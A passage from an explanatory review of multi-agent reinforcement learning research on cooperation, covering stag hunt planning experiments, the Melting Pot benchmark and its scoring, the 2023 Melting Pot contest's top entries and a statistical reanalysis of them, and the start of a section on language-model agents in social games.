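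In another experiment, agents chose their own targets but differed in how often they reconsidered them. A stag required four hunters, and an episode lasted 50 steps. The table shows the group's payoff on a normalised scale:

| When agents planned | Share of a stag worth 10 | Share of a stag worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| At every tenth step | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| During the first five steps only | 0.562 | 0.684 |
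| At the first step only | 0.510 | 0.782 |

When stags were very valuable, agents that planned once and never reconsidered did better than agents that planned continually, but continual planning was best when stags were worth less. Huang and colleagues argue that agents that keep replanning react too strongly to chance movements and give up on joint hunts too soon, while agents that stick to a target are easier for others to predict.

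The third row does not fit this explanation well. Agents that planned for five steps and then committed for the other 45 were just as predictable for most of the episode, yet they did worse than the continual planners when the stags were more valuable. Perhaps agents were more optimistic when they made their first plan. Before anyone has moved, an agent has no evidence that the others are heading for hares, so a very valuable stag seems worth pursuing. A few steps later, some agents may have seen enough to choose a hare and stuck to it. The advantage would then come from committing to the stag before doubts arise, not from commitment in general.

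When Huang and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the best mix of agents for the group, the most strongly committed agents usually earned less than the most flexible ones. A selfish agent would therefore have a reason to stay flexible and let others commit, even in a game where everyone gains from hunting together.

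## Melting Pot, a test of trained populations with unfamiliar partners

In most of the games described so far, agents played with their training partners, so their success may have depended on habits that only those partners shared. Suppose players collect red, green or blue tokens and earn a reward only when two players with the same colour meet. One group may settle on red and another on blue, and the two groups will do equally well. A red player that joins the blue group earns nothing, although it is as skilled as before.

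*Zero-shot coordination* is cooperation with new partners without further training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) distinguishes two ways to improve it: training methods that avoid arbitrary conventions, and training with a varied set of partners. More variety doesn't always help. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), produced a more varied set of training partners for the cooking game Overcooked than earlier methods had, but agents trained with them coordinated worse with new partners.

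In mixed-motive games, unfamiliar partners may also have different goals. An agent that has only met cooperators has had no reason to learn how to deal with a defector. Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing trained agents with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains its purpose with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. They have to drive well in both cases, among drivers they never met in training, and traffic must still flow if every car drives as they do.

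### The games and the protocol

A game's *substrate* is its physical world and rules, without the players. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates for 2 to 16 players. Clean Up is the river-cleaning game Cleanup. Commons Harvest is the apple game Harvest in three versions, which have an open field, rooms that one agent can guard, and rooms that need two agents to guard them.

Several other substrates, whose names end in "in the Matrix", turn a payoff table into a game of movement. Players collect tokens that stand for the choices in the table, and when two players interact, each receives a reward that depends on the tokens both hold. Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix uses the payoffs given earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1). A player with three "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token plays a mixture of 75 percent cooperation and 25 percent defection, so it receives 0.75 × 3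 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25 against a player who holds only "cooperate" tokens.

A test has four steps:

1. Train a population of agents on the substrate, by any method.
2. Freeze their policies. The agents can still respond to what they see during an episode, but they no longer learn from reward.
3. Put some of them, the *focal population*, into the game with a *background population* of other trained agents that they have never met. A substrate with a particular background population is a *scenario*, and no agent under test may train in it.
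4. Average the rewards of the focal agents.

The result is the focal *per-capita return*:

(1/m) × Σ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

The sum is over all players. Rᵢ is player i's total reward in an episode, and E[Rᵢ] is its average over many episodes and random choices of agents. cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, and m is the number of focal players. If three focal agents earn 300, 240 and 60, the focal return is 200, whatever the background agents earn.

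In *resident mode*, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether a few strangers disrupt the way they play together. In *visitor mode*, they are the minority and usually have to adapt to the strangers' habits. Some scenarios split the players evenly. A further test, *universalization*, fills every place with a copy of the same focal agent. It exposes groups that rely on a fixed division of labour. In a game about running two linked chemical cycles, one group earned about 238 per agent with its training partners but only 1.5 under universalization.

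A high focal return can come from cooperation or from exploitation. In one Clean Up scenario, three focal agents join four altruists that clean the river and rarely eat, and the designers consider it right for the focal agents to eat the apples. In a Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a single focal agent does best by defecting against seven cooperators. The score therefore measures capability, meaning how well the focal group does for itself. Leibo and colleagues suggest also recording how much the background agents earn and how equally, which would reveal harm that the main score leaves out.

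Rewards differ greatly between games, so the researchers convert them to a common scale:

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return)

The worst and best returns are the lowest and highest among the agents compared. The worst usually comes from an agent that moves at random. The best often comes from an *exploiter*, an agent trained directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward. When a lone visitor joined cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the random agent earned 1.9 and the exploiter earned 55.7. An agent that earned 30.9 therefore scored (30.9 − 1.9)/(55.7 − 1.9), or 0.54.

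### How the researchers built the strangers

Melting Pot needs many different unfamiliar partners, and programming each one by hand would take a lot of work, so Leibo and colleagues trained most of them with reinforcement learning. A designer first decided how a background agent should behave, then chose rewards meant to produce that behaviour. These rewards could depend on events that are not reported to the focal agents. The researchers ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other agents and rejected those that did not behave as intended.

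Some behaviour was too complicated to train with a single reward, so the researchers trained a "puppet", a network that could pursue any of several goals, and wrote a short program to switch between them. One puppet in Clean Up cleans only while other players are cleaning. In Prisoner's Dilemma, some background agents cooperate until partners have defected on them twice, then defect against everyone for the rest of the episode.

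The two-entrance version of Commons Harvest needed unfamiliar agents that could trust a partner to guard the other door and not overharvest, but the researchers did not know how to train this skill. Instead, they penalised agents in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The agents learned to guard one door and eat only on their own side, which made them reliable partners even though they had not learned to trust.

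### What a better algorithm changed

The 2021 benchmark compared three learning algorithms on more than 80 scenarios. A3C was a well-established general method. V-MPO was newer and among the best on many single-agent tasks. OPRE, designed for games with several players, chooses among 16 learned ways of responding to the others. Each agent trained for a billion steps, compared with 40 million in the 2017 Gathering experiment.

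V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. Leibo and colleagues report that it was ahead in competitive games, while all three performed similarly in mixed-motive ones. The table gives the focal returns of selfish agents, which trained on their own rewards, in five scenarios:

| Scenario | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| King of the Hill, a team contest for territory, against an unfamiliar team | −895 | −942 | 628 |
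| Commons Harvest with rooms, two strangers among 16 players | 48.3 | 47.6 | 96.8 |
| Commons Harvest in an open field, two strangers among 16 players | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one visitor among cooperators | 30.9 | 28.2 | 21.3 |
| Stag Hunt, one visitor among stag hunters | 34.2 | 34.1 | 29.8 |

"Performed similarly" describes an average over quite different games, as the two Commons Harvest rows show. V-MPO agents earned twice as much as the others where an agent could guard its own room, but no more than the others in the open field. An agent that controls a room gets all the benefit of leaving apples to regrow, so the problem is close to a single-agent task, and V-MPO was already strong at those.

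### Selfish and prosocial training

The researchers also trained each algorithm prosocially, by rewarding every agent with the group's average reward. They left out the purely competitive games, where that average is always zero. In the open field of Commons Harvest, this made far more difference than the choice of algorithm:

| Players in the open field | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Random play |
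|---|---|---|---|
| 16 that trained together | 16.1 to 16.3 | 51.2 to 65.7 | 30.0 |
| 14 focal agents and 2 greedy strangers | 16.1 to 16.2 | 16.4 to 24.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 focal agents and 6 greedy strangers | 15.9 to 16.7 | 5.5 to 13.4 | 2.3 |

After a billion steps of training, selfish agents collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random. Prosocial agents did three to four times as well as selfish ones when all their partners were familiar. That advantage shrank when they played with two greedy strangers and became a disadvantage with six, probably because the strangers ate the apples that the prosocial agents left to regrow.

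In Clean Up, selfish agents trained with any of the three algorithms earned nothing with their training partners because too few of them cleaned the river. Prosocial agents, the only ones to do clearly better than random play, earned 36.9 with A3C, 72.8 with OPRE and 188.6 with V-MPO. The algorithm made a large difference only among prosocial agents, which had a reason to clean.

Across the whole suite, however, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest two reasons. A shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its actions helped, and an agent can receive it while others do the work. Prosocial agents also train only with cooperators, so defectors can exploit them. In Stag Hunt, for example, prosocial OPRE agents earned more than selfish ones with their training partners (41.6 against 29.5), but a lone prosocial agent among hare hunters earned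 only 2.4, compared with 26.4 for a selfish one. In Bach or Stravinsky, where two players want to match choices but prefer different ones, prosocial A3C agents did about as well as selfish ones in training. With unfamiliar partners who always chose Bach, the prosocial agents earned 1.9 and the selfish ones 8.3.

Exploitation can't fully explain the Stag Hunt results. Prosocial OPRE visitors also earned less than half as much as selfish ones among strangers who nearly always hunted stags (16.4 versus 34.1), and a stag hunter gains nothing at its partner's expense. Perhaps the prosocial agents had learned less about seeking out their own encounters, since training rewarded them just as much for encounters between others.

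These results are compatible with Peysakhovich and Lerer's finding that a prosocial agent can lead a selfish partner to hunt the stag. In that study, the selfish partners were still learning and could discover that hunting the stag had become more rewarding. The background agents in Melting Pot have stopped learning, so a prosocial visitor can't change their policies, although some do respond to how others behave during an episode.

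In scenarios where the focal agents were not the majority, the unfamiliar background agents earned more on average with partners trained to be prosocial than with selfish ones. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their share of the work.

### When training on the test itself fails

The exploiters trained with the same partners they would meet in the test, which should have given them a great advantage. Among the altruistic cleaners in Clean Up, they earned 722.6 each, at least twice as much as selfish agents that had not trained with those partners. But when four exploiters played with three agents that never cleaned, they earned nothing, while prosocial agents that had never met those three earned between 3.5 and 28.4.

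Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to selfish reward maximisation in games that require cooperation. Each exploiter trains to maximise its own reward, so several exploiters playing together face the same dilemma among themselves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that shared rewards within the focal group would give a better idea of what is possible.

Exploiters also failed in some competitive games, for a different reason. Their opponents were already strong when training began, so the exploiters rarely succeeded and had little to learn from. Agents that trained with one another faced opponents that improved at the same pace.

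Focal agents can earn a decent return without having learned anything. In one cooking game, no population earned any reward in training. When a single focal agent joined three competent strangers, a V-MPO agent earned 125 and an agent that moved at random earned 199. The strangers did the cooking, and the random agent got in their way less than the V-MPO agent did.

### Network size

The benchmark did not vary agent capacity. Every agent had two convolutional layers of the same size for processing the image and a memory layer of 128 units. OPRE had some extra structure for choosing among its 16 responses, and V-MPO had a layer that rescales its value estimates. The results therefore compare algorithms and objectives, and can't show whether a larger network would have made the same agents more or less cooperative. Each algorithm was also trained only once per substrate, so some of the smaller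 differences may be due to chance.

Testing the effect of capacity would require training one algorithm several times at each of several network sizes. This would take a lot of computation on 21 games, though less on the nine games that Guo and colleagues rebuilt to run on graphics processors in *SocialJax*.

### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It also added *roles*, which let players in the same game have different abilities or tastes. In a berry-planting game, for example, half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green. The researchers ran each algorithm three times per substrate, again with networks of the same size.

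A3C, renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, with V-MPO second and OPRE third. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was PopArt, the rescaling layer that only V-MPO had in 2021 but all three algorithms now had. It lets an agent use the same learning settings whether a game's rewards are tiny or huge. If they are right, much of V-MPO's lead in 2021 came from this one component. They also mention new scenarios and a different computing setup as possible reasons for OPRE's poor result.

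Prosocial agents again did worse overall but did best in several social dilemmas, including Clean Up, Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest. They also did best in Stag Hunt, where they had done badly in 2021. The new version of Melting Pot has different scenarios, adds a two-player Stag Hunt and uses retuned agents, so the change could have several causes. None of the agents playing with strangers did much better than random play in the cooking games, Running with Scissors (a form of rock, paper, scissors) or Capture the Flag.

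Agapiou and colleagues point out that the scale from 0 to 1 can be misleading. When the exploiter does no better than random play, even a mediocre agent may set the upper end of the scale and score 1. In Coins, two players collect coins, and taking one of the other player's colour harms that player. Random play earns a large negative return, which sets the lower end of the scale. Suppose it earns −200 and the best agent in the comparison earns 5. An agent that earns 0 then scores 200/205, or 0.98. All the algorithms scored well in Coins, but none of them had learned to cooperate.

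### Results since 2024

Later studies use different scenarios, numbers of players and scales, so their scores do not form a single ranking. Some don't test agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) uses four Melting Pot games but gives all the agents one shared reward and leaves out the test scenarios. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three of the games to check whether agents keep to assigned personalities.

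The strongest of these results in the open field of Commons Harvest comes from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Its method trains selfish agents while taking into account how other players will respond. An action's *advantage* is how much better a player can expect to do by taking it than that player would do on average. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage for the agent more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the agent's accumulated advantage by the other player's current advantage. This makes actions that benefit the other player more likely if the agent has done well so far and less likely if it has done badly. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

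Five copies of the trained agent played with two unfamiliar greedy agents in each of two scenarios. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an exploiter scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, while no other agent in the comparison averaged more than about 0.94. They kept more apple patches alive for longer, although each was maximising its own reward. The comparison with the Melting Pot baselines doesn't isolate the effect of the new learning rule, because the method also used a different kind of network, a transformer, and the score is for the best of ten training runs.

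Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, took a different approach. Their agent, MRDG, stores examples of how other players behaved and uses the relevant ones to set part of its own network's weights during play. They tested it in one scenario from each of six games against three other methods designed for unfamiliar partners:

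| Game | MRDG's return | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 233 | 152 |
| Chicken | 34 | 27 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Stag Hunt | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Matching colours, all equally valuable | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Matching colours, some more valuable | 2.06 | 1.65 |

MRDG's lead in Stag Hunt is smaller than the variation between training runs. The researchers attribute its higher return in Chicken to its ability to cooperate or defect depending on what its partner does, while the other methods mostly settled on mutual cooperation and earned less. If they are right, the more capable agent in that game was the less cooperative one. Without the component that sets the weights, MRDG earned about half as much in both Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, so responding to the particular partner mattered in both.

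*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that agents that predict their partner's intentions outperformed the other methods it compared in two-player Coop Mining. Their partners were three official background agents that they had not trained with.

*Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested a language-model agent in 30 scenarios. The agent writes down guesses about another player's strategy, checks them against what the player does next, and plans around the guess that predicts best. It earned more than the other methods in every scenario of two-player Running with Scissors and of a cooking game. In Prisoner's Dilemma, it was best in five of ten scenarios, but OPRE had the highest return overall. The paper suggests that OPRE collected tokens more efficiently, while the language-model agent often walked across the map for tokens it could have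 found nearby. An agent can also do well in this game with a simple fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat, without working out what its partner is doing.

*Hypothetical Minds* also compared the same agent with three underlying language models. GPT-4 did best in every game. Llama-3-70B outperformed GPT-3.5 in two-player Running with Scissors, which is competitive, and in the cooking game, which is cooperative, but it earned less than GPT-3.5 in Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma.

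## The 2023 Melting Pot contest and what its top entries did

Melting Pot's main score measures how well a group of agents does for itself, whether by cooperating with strangers or by exploiting them. In 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind used this score to rank entries in a public contest on cooperation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. Eight teams beat the best results from earlier research, according to the organisers' report, *Melting Pot Contest* by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024). The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, and in one game its agents followed a rule to attack strangers but not each other.

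### What the organisers wanted to measure

Trivedi and colleagues define *cooperative intelligence* as how well an agent can reach its own goals while raising social welfare, across many environments and many kinds of partners. An agent that sacrifices itself for others falls short because it does not achieve its own goals, and a successful bully falls short because it harms the group. The organisers wanted to encourage skills that help cooperation more than anything else. This is difficult because many social skills are useful for more than cooperation. For example, an agent that can credibly promise to keep the peace may also be able to make a credible threat.

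The organisers measured social welfare as the total return of all players, but ranked entries by focal per-capita return, the average reward of the entrant's own agents. To connect this score with cooperation, they chose scenarios in which an agent could achieve its goals while promoting welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, makes the stronger claim that agents must cooperate to earn a high return in these settings.

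The ranking depends on that stronger claim, which doesn't always hold. One of the public test scenarios had focal agents play Prisoner's Dilemma with strangers that always cooperated. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), whose team came second, give the contest's payoffs in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*. These payoffs match the ones used earlier, except that the temptation T is 5 instead of 4. If a focal agent cooperates with such a stranger, both earn 3. If it defects, it earns 5 and the stranger earns nothing, so the focal agent's score rises while the pair's total falls from 6 to 5.

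Other scenarios made defection costly, because the strangers retaliated for the rest of the episode after one, two or three defections.

### The four games

The organisers picked four of Melting Pot's more than 50 substrates:

| Game | Players | How a player earns rewards | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Picking apples, which grow only if the river is clean enough | Who does the cleaning |
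| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Meeting others while holding tokens for cooperation or defection | Whether to exploit a partner |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eating berries, which ripen faster when their colour is more common | Which colour to plant |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claiming walls, which then pay their owner at random times | Whether to take other players' walls |

Players in Allelopathic Harvest prefer different colours, so they all gain from settling on one colour but disagree about which it should be.

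In Territory: Rooms, players can use a beam to destroy walls and remove each other. Other players can then claim the removed player's walls. Removal lasts for the rest of the episode, and longer removals made attacks more worthwhile in Gathering.

### Phases and scoring

The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
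| Development | 22 public | 73 | 4 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 held-out | 23 | 20 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 51 held-out | 23 | 80 | 8 |

During development, teams could study the background agents' code and submit two entries a day. In the ten-day practice phase, they saw only their scores on the hidden scenarios but could still change their agents in response. For the final evaluation, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted.

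The organisers drew the 12 practice scenarios from the final 51, so teams had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final test. The other 39 scenarios were new, but they varied the same features as the public ones, such as the number of strangers or how quickly they retaliated.

According to AIcrowd, the platform that ran the contest, a score of 0 in each scenario matched the worst baseline in Melting Pot 2.0 and a score of 1 matched the best. A team's final score was the average of its scores in the four games. Scores could go above 1, so a very good result in one game could make up for poor results elsewhere. For example, a team that scored 3.0 in one game and 0.6 in each of the others would average 1.2 and beat a team that scored 1.1 in all four, even though only the second team beat the best baseline in every game.

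### What the teams built

Many teams started from the organisers' example code, which trained independent learners with a standard algorithm. The leading entries included hand-written programs, agents trained on altered rewards and a mixture of training and fixed rules.

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate program for each game, watched the programs play, and corrected the weaknesses it found. Trivedi and colleagues think that this worked well because the rules of the four games are easy to understand, and that trained agents might have had the advantage in more complicated games.

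In Clean Up, the winning agents first line up along a wall. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners, and the others in the line only pick apples. A cleaner leaves to pick apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has recently seen enough other players in the water. It goes back to cleaning when it stops seeing apples. These rules provide the division of labour that selfish learners had failed to develop in the 2021 tests.

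The same team won this contest on cooperation with agents that defected by default in one of the four games, Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents prefer red tokens, which stand for defection, and collect green ones only when they see no red. The team was weak in this game, where its agents defected against each other as well as against strangers.

Another team with hand-written rules, monkey_king, made its agents cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemma and switch to defection only after others defected repeatedly. Hand-written rules therefore didn't necessarily produce defectors.

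Qin and colleagues combined training with fixed rules. One neural network identified what was on each square of the image, and another, with a memory, estimated the value of each action. They trained the agents by *value decomposition*, which treats the value of the group's joint action as a sum:

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

Here Qᵢ is agent i's estimate for its own action. Training adjusts all the estimates so that their sum predicts the group's total reward. Each agent can then choose the action with the highest estimate without knowing what the others will choose. The team also added hand-written strategies for particular games.

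Two other teams mainly changed the rewards:

- Tess-v1 gave its Prisoner's Dilemma agents 30 points for a cooperative interaction and took away 1 for picking up a "defect" token. In Clean Up, whenever anyone ate an apple, agents that had recently cleaned received a reward. In Territory, however, eliminating a player earned 1 point and claiming a wall only 0.75.
- MeltingTeam rewarded mutual cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma and nothing else. In Clean Up, agents received the group's average reward plus a bonus for cleaning, which the team kept smaller than the reward for an apple so that cleaning would not become a goal in itself.

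Both teams' agents could learn to cooperate because their designers had decided in advance which behaviour to reward. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether better learners would discover cooperation from the games' own rewards.

### Recognising members of the group

MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy for Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with members of an agent's own group and exploit strangers. But it found group members too hard to recognise from images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

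The contest allowed no direct communication between agents, so other teams used visible actions as signals:

- In Territory, the winning agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the beam that claims walls. A neighbour that does not do the same must be a stranger. Agents that meet later also greet each other with this beam. Since there are only eight other players to greet, any player that fires it more than eight times must be a stranger too.
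- Qin and colleagues' agents start Territory by colouring only certain walls, and look for others that do the same.
- In Allelopathic Harvest, Qin and colleagues wanted their agents to turn blue, an unpopular colour, once the berries were all one colour.
- In Clean Up, both teams with hand-written rules made their agents line up at the start. The monkey_king agents then counted the members of their group and divided the work accordingly.

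In Territory, the winning agents use this information to decide whom to attack. They take over strangers' walls and, from step 70, break through other walls to reach more territory. They also try to get strangers into their line of fire and exploit the delay before a stranger can shoot again. Trivedi and colleagues describe a video from the contest in which two focal agents first eliminate the only background agent and then share the territory.

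Invented numbers show how this affects the score. Suppose three players hold 20 walls each, and each wall earns 1 point. Two focal agents eliminate the third player and take 10 of its walls each:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each focal agent's return | 20 | 30 |
| The stranger's return | 20 | 0 |
| Total return | 60 | 60 |
| Product of the three returns | 8,000 | 0 |

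The focal return rises by half, while the total return, the organisers' measure of social welfare, stays the same. In practice the total would probably fall a little, because the attackers spend time fighting and may destroy some walls, but even a ranking by total return would hardly penalise the attack. The product of the returns, known as Nash welfare, and the return of the worst-off player both fall to zero, so either measure would reflect the harm. Trivedi and colleagues mention both alternatives and say they used the total for simplicity.

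Recognition doesn't always lead to violence. In a Clean Up scenario, the background agents cleaned the river if they saw a focal agent cleaning. The focal agents lined up to identify each other, one of them cleaned until the background agents started, and then all the focal agents ate apples. The organisers don't consider this necessarily antisocial. The river gets cleaned and the background agents may also benefit from the apples, but the focal agents leave most of the work to them.

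### Results across strangers and games

The organisers found that, among the top 12 teams, those with high focal returns often left the background agents with low ones. The problem was especially severe with hand-written programs. A low background return does not prove exploitation, because some background agents earn little whatever their partners do. But all the teams faced the same background agents, so differences in background returns between teams must come from the focal agents or from chance.

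The top two teams also owed their places to a few games and did very badly in others. Among eight entries the organisers examined in detail, the winner was the weakest in Prisoner's Dilemma, and an entry from a low-ranked team was the best in Allelopathic Harvest. The organisers suspect that the top two teams had tuned their agents too closely to particular games. The runner-up's bad result in Allelopathic Harvest has a simpler explanation. Qin and colleagues report that they had swapped the codes for red and blue in that game and found the mistake only on the last day.

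The organisers recalculated the scores without the best and worst quarters of episodes to check whether a few unusual episodes had determined the ranking. The order of the teams stayed the same, though their scores moved closer together. This check leaves out individual episodes, so it does not remove the advantage of excelling in one or two games.

Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons from the contest:

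1. Hand-written programs exploited the difference between focal and background agents more than trained agents did. The organisers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit it, and had not planned for programs whose authors knew how the test worked.
2. Ranking teams within each game would have stopped them from winning through a few exceptional results. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones, so future contests should vary them more.
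3. Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than the focal return alone.

The runner-up's trained agents also relied on hand-written signals to identify strangers, so the hand-written and trained agents were not entirely distinct. A learner could in principle discover such signals on its own if training included strangers and rewarded agents for treating them differently. Changing the scoring would therefore be safer than banning hand-written programs.

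The contest did achieve one aim of the original proposal in NeurIPS's *Melting Pot Contest*, which was to study what kinds of solutions current definitions of cooperative intelligence lead people to build. The organisers planned to use what they learned in a successor contest for language-model agents, which *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes.

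### Estimating the abilities behind a score

Two teams can have the same average score even though one might do well with every kind of stranger, while the other does very well in easy scenarios and fails whenever it has to return a favour. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such cases with a *measurement layout*. This statistical model infers an entry's abilities from its scores and from what each test requires.

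The contest organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with 16 possible demands, each either present or absent. For example, a scenario might require agents to follow an existing convention, to reciprocate or to play as visitors. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands. They converted scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted the model separately to each entry. The expected score in scenario i is a product of seven factors, one for each demand j:

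Λᵢ = λᵢ₁ × λᵢ₂ × … × λᵢ₇

λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ

δᵢⱼ is 1 if scenario i has demand j and 0 if it does not. When the demand is present, the factor equals θⱼ, the entry's ability to meet it. When the demand is absent, the factor equals ρ, the entry's *base chance*, which is the same for all seven demands. Both θⱼ and ρ lie between 0 and 1. Actual scores vary randomly around the expected score, and the model looks for the abilities and base chance that best explain them.

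Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.9. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its expected score is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If two demands are present and the entry's abilities to meet them are 0.5 and 0.6, the expected score is 0.9⁵ × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.18.

Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when no demands are present, but in their formula that probability is the base chance to the seventh power. Small differences in base chance therefore produce large differences in expected score. The estimates ranged from about 0.74 to 0.85, which correspond to expected scores of about 0.12 and 0.32 in a scenario without demands.

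The next table uses the researchers' estimates for the winning team's best entry and for one entry from a lower-placed team, labelled Team 5. The last two rows apply the formula to those estimates.

| | Winner | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.803 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.705 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.678 |
| Expected score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score when a scenario demands only these two abilities | 0.10 | 0.16 |

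The winner does better than Team 5 in scenarios where none of the seven demands applies, but Team 5 does better where agents must reciprocate and follow conventions. Team 5 might have finished ahead if the contest had included more scenarios that require reciprocating and following conventions.

The overall results are similar. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones showed more reciprocity and convention following. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or dealing with time pressure. However, the winner did better than Team 5 on one social ability, with an estimated ability as a visitor of 0.974 compared with 0.635. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial abilities.

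### How reliable the reanalysis is

The choice of demands weakens this conclusion. Partner choice, ostracism and time pressure applied to exactly the same scenarios, as did teaching and sanctioning, so Tešić and colleagues kept one label from each group and removed the other three. The ability they call "time pressure" could therefore just as well be skill at choosing partners. They then dropped six more labels because scores were not lower in scenarios with those demands. A scenario with only dropped demands counts as having none, although it may still require cooperation.

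The researchers based this choice on correlations across the 18 higher-scoring entries, leaving out eight lower-scoring ones. They therefore kept the demands that were associated with poor results among the stronger entries. This makes strong entries more likely to appear to lack the abilities those demands require, even if they are no less cooperative in general.

The finding about base chances is also less surprising than it sounds, because most demands are absent from most scenarios and the base chance therefore supplies most of the factors in the formula. So an entry with a high average score will nearly always have a high base chance. A high base chance could reflect an ability to exploit strangers, but it could also reflect harmless skills such as finding berries quickly or avoiding obstacles.

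The model did not account for which game a scenario belonged to. An earlier analysis by Trivedi and colleagues had found that whether the game was Clean Up or Territory was among the most useful predictors of scores. In the public scenarios, strangers that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and Prisoner's Dilemma. If the held-out scenarios are similar, an entry's low "reciprocity" could just mean that it plays one of those games badly. That may be true of the winner, whose agents defected by default in Prisoner's Dilemma.

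Tešić and colleagues tested the model on scores it had not seen and compared ability profiles only for entries where it explained more than a quarter of the variation. For several entries, neither this model nor more flexible ones predicted scores well. Even the successful predictions were fairly easy, because the model had almost always seen other episodes of the same scenario. The researchers split the data by groups of five episodes, not by scenario, so the test doesn't show that the model could predict results in a new scenario. They also caution that some demands appear in too few scenarios to distinguish the entries' abilities reliably.

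The reanalysis therefore adds little evidence that the top entries were uncooperative. Their published rules, the videos and the background agents' returns are better evidence.

### What a winning score measures

The focal return measures a form of cooperation, because entrants' agents had to avoid harming each other, and in Clean Up some had to work while others ate. But a high score is weak evidence of cooperation with strangers, the part of the definition that the contest was meant to test. For example, the score rewards the winning rules for Territory, which achieve the agents' own goals but violate the definition's requirement to promote the welfare of others.

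Adding the background agents' return to the score would help, but the score would also need a baseline. Background agents that never clean the river may earn a lot because the focal agents let themselves be exploited, while those that mostly clean may earn little even with considerate partners. A fairer test would replace the focal agents with a fixed reference group in the same scenario and measure how the background agents' return changes. An entry that raises its own return without lowering theirs would have a much better claim to cooperative intelligence.

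The contest does not show how agent capacity affects cooperation. The winning agents followed hand-written rules and had no neural network, and the trained entries differed in their rewards, algorithms and training partners as well as their networks. Much of what the contest measured was the skill of the human designers, who understood the scoring and wrote rules or rewards to suit it.

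## Contests and experiments with language-model agents

The agents in Gathering, Wolfpack and Harvest started by acting at random and learned a single game from its rewards. A language-model agent starts with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. A program describes the current situation to the model in words and carries out the action in the model's reply. The model's weights normally stay fixed during play, so the agent adapts only through the text in its input, including its own earlier notes.

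A language-model agent doesn't have to discover all the rules. The learners in Perolat and colleagues' Harvest had to learn from experience that a stripped patch stays bare. In *OpenSocialJax*, which includes a later version of that game, Guo and colleagues state this in the prompt. The agent's aim also comes from the prompt. A deep Q-network learns to maximise whatever reward the game gives, but a language model told to maximise its own score, or the group's, may not do exactly that.

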